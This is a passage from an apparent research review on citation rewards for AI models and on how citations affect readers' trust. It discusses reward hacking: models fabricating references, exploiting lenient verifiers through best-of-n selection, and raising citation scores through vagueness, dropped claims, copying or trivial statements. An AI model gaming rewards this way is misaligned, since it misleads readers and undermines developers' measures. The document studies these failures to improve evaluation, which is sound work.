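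With only one run of each kind, the difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the reward did harm. The ScholarQA result is the most informative, because citation precision and recall make up half of that benchmark's score. A fall of ten points in both would have lowered the total by five, so citations can't have got much worse unless something else improved. But both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the experiment shows that the agent didn't need the reward after that point, but not whether it mattered earlier.

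A reward can also be computed without a verifier. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a citation in a published paper and had a small model search for the missing work. The reward was 1 if the model chose the cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training on only 350 examples raised its accuracy on 299 newer passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. A model can't earn this reward by fooling a verifier, but it gets nothing for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and it can get the full reward for matching a bad citation.

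### An experiment on fake citations

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it, so training on such ratings could teach models to invent references. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, fixing the hypotheses and most of the analysis before querying any model.

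The study uses 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third real but obscure works, and a third works that don't exist. Twelve versions of open models, from three families, answered the questions without a search engine. Each family has a base model, trained only to continue text, and versions from three later stages of the training that turns it into an assistant. The study then checked 40,840 citations using databases and a language model with web access.

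Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where an honest answer exists but the model is unlikely to know it. The estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose for these works from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the last stage, but no more steeply than for well-known works. The prediction failed again when Naboulsi added three more models to give the test more power.

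The clearest result came from changing the prompt while leaving the models alone.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request raised fabrication by 39.5 points in the trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Longer answers don't explain this, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources led to a fabrication rate of only about 45% in the trained models. The drop in the base models is weak evidence of honesty, since they mostly stopped citing anything. Fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7% in one of the models added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, and the difference shrank to 41.5 points.

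Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because a model that has only learned to follow instructions would produce the same result, supplying references when asked whether or not it has learned any. The timing also counts against an explanation based on reward, since most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward for its own.

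A further experiment shows that a careless reward would mostly favour answers with more citations. Naboulsi trained a simple evaluator on surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, with nearly all the pairs tied.

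The absolute rates are uncertain because the automatic pipeline makes errors. In a check against one person's labels, it found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The study also covers only fabricated references, and it didn't test whether rewards like the one for DR Tulu, which check that a source exists and supports the claim, reduce fabrication.

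### Why selecting on a score weakens it

A reward that checks support still depends on a verifier, and choosing whatever the verifier likes best makes its verdicts less reliable. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts an unsupporting passage 10% of the time. If a system tries 20 such passages for a claim, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The chance of at least one false positive is 41% with five passages and more than 99% with 50. A scorer with 90% specificity on single passages has a specificity of 12% when a system tries 20 passages and keeps the highest-scoring one.

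Suppose a system makes 100 claims, and nothing on the web supports 50 of them. If it tries 20 passages for each of those 50, it will find a passage that the verifier wrongly accepts for about 44. The verifier then reports support for well over 90% of the 100 claims, when the true figure is at most 50%. The inflation would be smaller in practice because real passages resemble each other, but it does occur. When Bohnet and colleagues used AutoAIS to choose from 50 passages, human ratings rose by less than the AutoAIS scores suggested. Goo and colleagues' guard limits the problem by proposing only one replacement passage for each flagged citation.

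A second verifier that isn't used to make the choice can catch many of these errors. If it also accepts 10% of unsupporting passages, and its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, only about 9% of the unsupported claims pass both checks. The benefit is smaller if the two verifiers make the same mistakes, as related language models often do.

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. Choi and colleagues, for example, sampled eight attempts at each training passage and adjusted the model towards those that earned the reward. If a verifier assigned the reward, it would wrongly reward some attempts, and the model could learn to reproduce them. A lenient verifier, as GPT-5.4-mini was in Leung and colleagues' test, would reward claims that go beyond their source, while a strict one like GPT-OSS-120B would penalise accurate paraphrase and so encourage copying.

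Training also undermines the guard's guarantee if the model learns to write unsupported claims that the guard's verifier scores highly, because its errors then no longer resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean better quality, although their reward covered much more than citations. A version of their model that skipped the initial training on example answers earned the highest reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the benchmarks. The remedy is to measure the result on something that was not used in the selection. Choi and colleagues used 60 questions to pick the best of 22 saved versions of their model, acknowledged that this made the winner look better than it was, and based their claims on a separate set of 299 questions.

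### Raising the score without informing the reader

A system can also raise its score even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The table applies the formula for DR Tulu's citation reward to the four-sentence answer about Lindmere's leaf-blower ban. Sentences A and B have full support, C has partial support ("Noise complaints fell by a third the next year"), and D needs a citation but has none.

| Version of the answer | Average *f* | Reward |
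|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C becomes vaguer: "Noise complaints fell the next year" | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Four obvious statements added that need no citation | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| D deleted | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Every sentence copied from a source and cited | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some of these changes can be improvements. Making C vaguer is more honest if nobody knows the size of the fall, and deleting D is right if the neighbouring towns never passed a ban. But deleting D raises the reward by just as much when D is true and a better search would have found a source for it.

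The evidence that systems do these things varies:

- **Dropping hard claims.** EFEC did this, and its attribution score rose as a result. Gao and colleagues blame its training data, which consisted of single sentences, so it hadn't learned to drop claims in order to score well.
- **Copying.** In ALCE, copying the top search result earned nearly full marks for citations, but this was a deliberate test. Shao and colleagues name word-for-word copying as a trick that their evolving criteria can detect and penalise, without reporting how often it occurred.
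- **Trivial statements and citations.** Xu and colleagues suspected that a similar rule, which gives full marks to sentences that need no citation, had inflated the scores of the LongCite models. A system could also add well-sourced citations for facts that every reader knows. None of these studies measured how often that happens.
- **Vagueness.** None of them measured this either. It would be hard to spot in an attribution score, since a vague claim with a good source gets the same mark as a precise one.

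A second measure can remove the advantage of most of these tricks, provided it falls when the answer becomes less useful. RARR uses preservation for this, and ALCE counts how many of the expected short answers a response contains. Shao and colleagues' criteria can require particular facts. A vague sentence can satisfy a criterion that asks an agent to "discuss benchmarks", but not one that asks it to name two particular benchmarks. More than half of the criteria based on search results specified what an answer should say, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory.

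## What citations do to readers' trust

A citation can affect even readers who never check it. It may help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or it may just make them accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

Researchers have measured trust, reliance and source checking, which are different things. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by asking people to rate an answer. Reliance is what people do with the answer, such as submitting it as their own, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that appropriate reliance depends partly on whether the advice is accurate. Checking a source is a separate act. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that people can check an answer without finding the error, or doubt an answer and rely on it anyway. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and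 few measured doubt directly.

### Ratings of trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer's text as citations, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

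Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 lower, only 0.13 above no citations. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The paper concludes that even random citations increase trust, but it doesn't test the 0.13-point difference directly, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The 0.27-point gap between random and valid citations is odd too. Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the cited answers, and in the rest a random citation looked the same as a valid one. For the checked answers alone to produce the gap, they would have had to lose nearly three points each. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the average of about 8.1 for all cited answers. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant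 than they are.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered experiment. They showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference, but this was a mild form of bad citation because any other links were unchanged.

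One answer in the study was supposed to explain how governments fight inflation, but it included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, including this one.

Neither experiment tested whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones. The presence of citations is a poor guide to accuracy, at least when comparing products. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 had a higher citation rate than Gemini 3 Pro (97.8% versus 84.7%) but lower accuracy (85.0% versus 93.7%). Across six chatbots, the two rates were not significantly correlated, though six is too few to rule out a correlation.

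### Votes in Search Arena

Search Arena is a public website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for the one they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from March to May 2025 and estimated how differences between the two answers changed the log-odds of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an increase of one standardised unit in citations multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.23.

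For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Users apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. Longer answers also won more votes (0.334), and they have room for more citations of both kinds, so part of the effect may be a preference for length. Some "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject, and users might have found them useful. Still, the result fits Liu, Zhang and Liang's finding that raters preferred the search engines with less precise citations.

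### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

The best evidence in favour of citations comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In this experiment, 308 US adults answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often people's final answer matched the AI's.

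| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as useful citations should. But people given sources still agreed with the AI's wrong answers about 70% of the time. Sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong, raising their confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when there was no explanation.

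The links were also unusually good. They came from Perplexity and were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers warn that broken or worthless links might make matters worse.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar effect for a different sort of citation. Each citation opens a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the window is easier to read.

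### Passages, explanations and warnings

If opening a whole document is too much work, the software can show the reader the relevant part. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people, who judged 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages that a search formula picked from it, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

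| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy are not statistically significant, but the types of error differ greatly. People with an explanation accepted nearly every right answer but missed most of the wrong ones. Passages saved 13 seconds without hurting the detection of errors, which agrees with Radevski and colleagues' user study. However, people with passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those who had the article. Three passages may not contain everything needed to confirm a list or a summary.

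The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading participants, because the researchers said a different AI would check each answer but had prompted the model to justify the answer. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. However, the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's grades also tended to agree with them, so a machine's verdict can sway even trained people.

Warnings have been less effective. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task.

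Li and Aral coloured text orange where the model's confidence was low and green where it was high. This lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each question. Using only orange lowered trust by a further 0.34 points. The experiment didn't test whether people doubted the sentences that deserved doubt, so the colouring may have made them trust the whole answer less.

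None of these experiments showed people a verifier's support score beside each citation. A flag on a doubtful claim would resemble the more specific warnings, which is encouraging. But readers might assume that unflagged claims are approved, and then a lenient verifier would do the same harm as the explanations.

### The argument that readers can check

Developers often defend citations on the grounds that readers can check them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

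1. The reader can open the source.
2. The reader does open it.
3. The reader can find the relevant passage.
4. The reader judges correctly whether it supports the claim.

If all four conditions hold, the reader will catch an unsupported claim. The first now mostly holds for leading models, since nearly all their links worked in the 2026 audit by Onweller and colleagues.

In two studies, readers seldom clicked on the sources cited in AI-generated answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study counted only the next page visited and the first three links, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, according to Pew Research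 Center. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) was a small study of nine chatbots in which 12 students seldom clicked on references, even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers.

| Study | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a cited link next | 1% of visits |
| Ding, Facciani and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
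| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, online | Clicking a source | 26% of answers with sources |
| The same paper, with people thinking aloud | Clicking a source | 64% |

People seem to check more when they have a task to get right, and even more when a researcher is listening. They also report far more clicking than Chapekis and colleagues recorded. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* describes a consumer survey in which half of daily AI search users said they click through to a cited source. This is compatible with the 1%, since someone can click occasionally and still ignore almost every link. Newer figures are still low. Search Engine Land reports that the click-through rate on searches with an AI Overview rose from 1.3%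 in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, although this measures traffic to websites rather than how often readers open citations.

Readers rarely check sources, and trusting the AI may make them check even less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), twenty users of Microsoft's Copilot told Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues that citations made answers seem more trustworthy and that they felt no need to check them. A citation can therefore discourage readers from checking the source. Readers also don't check wrong answers more often than right ones. In the reliance experiment, people given sources but no explanation clicked on them for 28% of the right answers and 28% of the wrong ones.

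The third premise depends on how citations are displayed. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) criticises the usual design, in which a number links to a whole document, and proposes citations that expand within the answer to show excerpts of the evidence. Verifying citations can be demanding even among experts. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a survey of 203 peer reviewers, 47% said that verifying a paper's citations took substantial mental effort, and 37% complained that it was unclear why the writer had chosen a source.

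As for the fourth, people who had the full article in Irons and colleagues' experiment missed about a quarter of the wrong answers, some of which were blatant, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. The researchers excluded articles whose source a participant never opened, so these results cover only people who had opened it. In the reliance experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Either clicking helped or careful people clicked more. A reader who judges perfectly can still be misled by a post-rationalised citation, if the model found the one page that supports its answer.

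At these rates, checking sources gives an individual reader little protection from errors. Someone who opens the sources for 10% of claims and catches 74% of the errors there will find about 7% of all errors. If they open the sources for only 1% of claims, they will find less than 1% of the errors.

### When only a few readers check

A defender of citations can reply that not every reader has to check them, just as the chance of an inspection keeps a restaurant's kitchen cleaner even if most diners never see it. Suppose 50,000 people read the same summary, 1% of them open a source, and 1% of those report a bad one. That would produce about five reports.

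The reply works best for text with many readers. KPMG withdrew its report after organisations named in it objected, and GPTZero could trace the errors because the report had endnotes to check. The reply works less well for a chatbot's answer to one person, where the chance of a complaint is one in 10,000. Over millions of answers, the provider would still get enough complaints to notice a problem, but that doesn't help a person who has already acted on a wrong answer.

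Discipline also requires consequences for errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several jurisdictions have also sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations. These penalties applied to those who used or deployed the AI, so they affect a model's developer only if its customers start to demand better citations.

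Ordinary users put less pressure on developers to cite accurately. Ding, Facciani and colleagues expected people who discovered a random citation to trust the chatbot less, but found no significant drop in their later ratings. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. A company that trained its model on such votes would have a reason to add citations but little reason to make sure they support the text.
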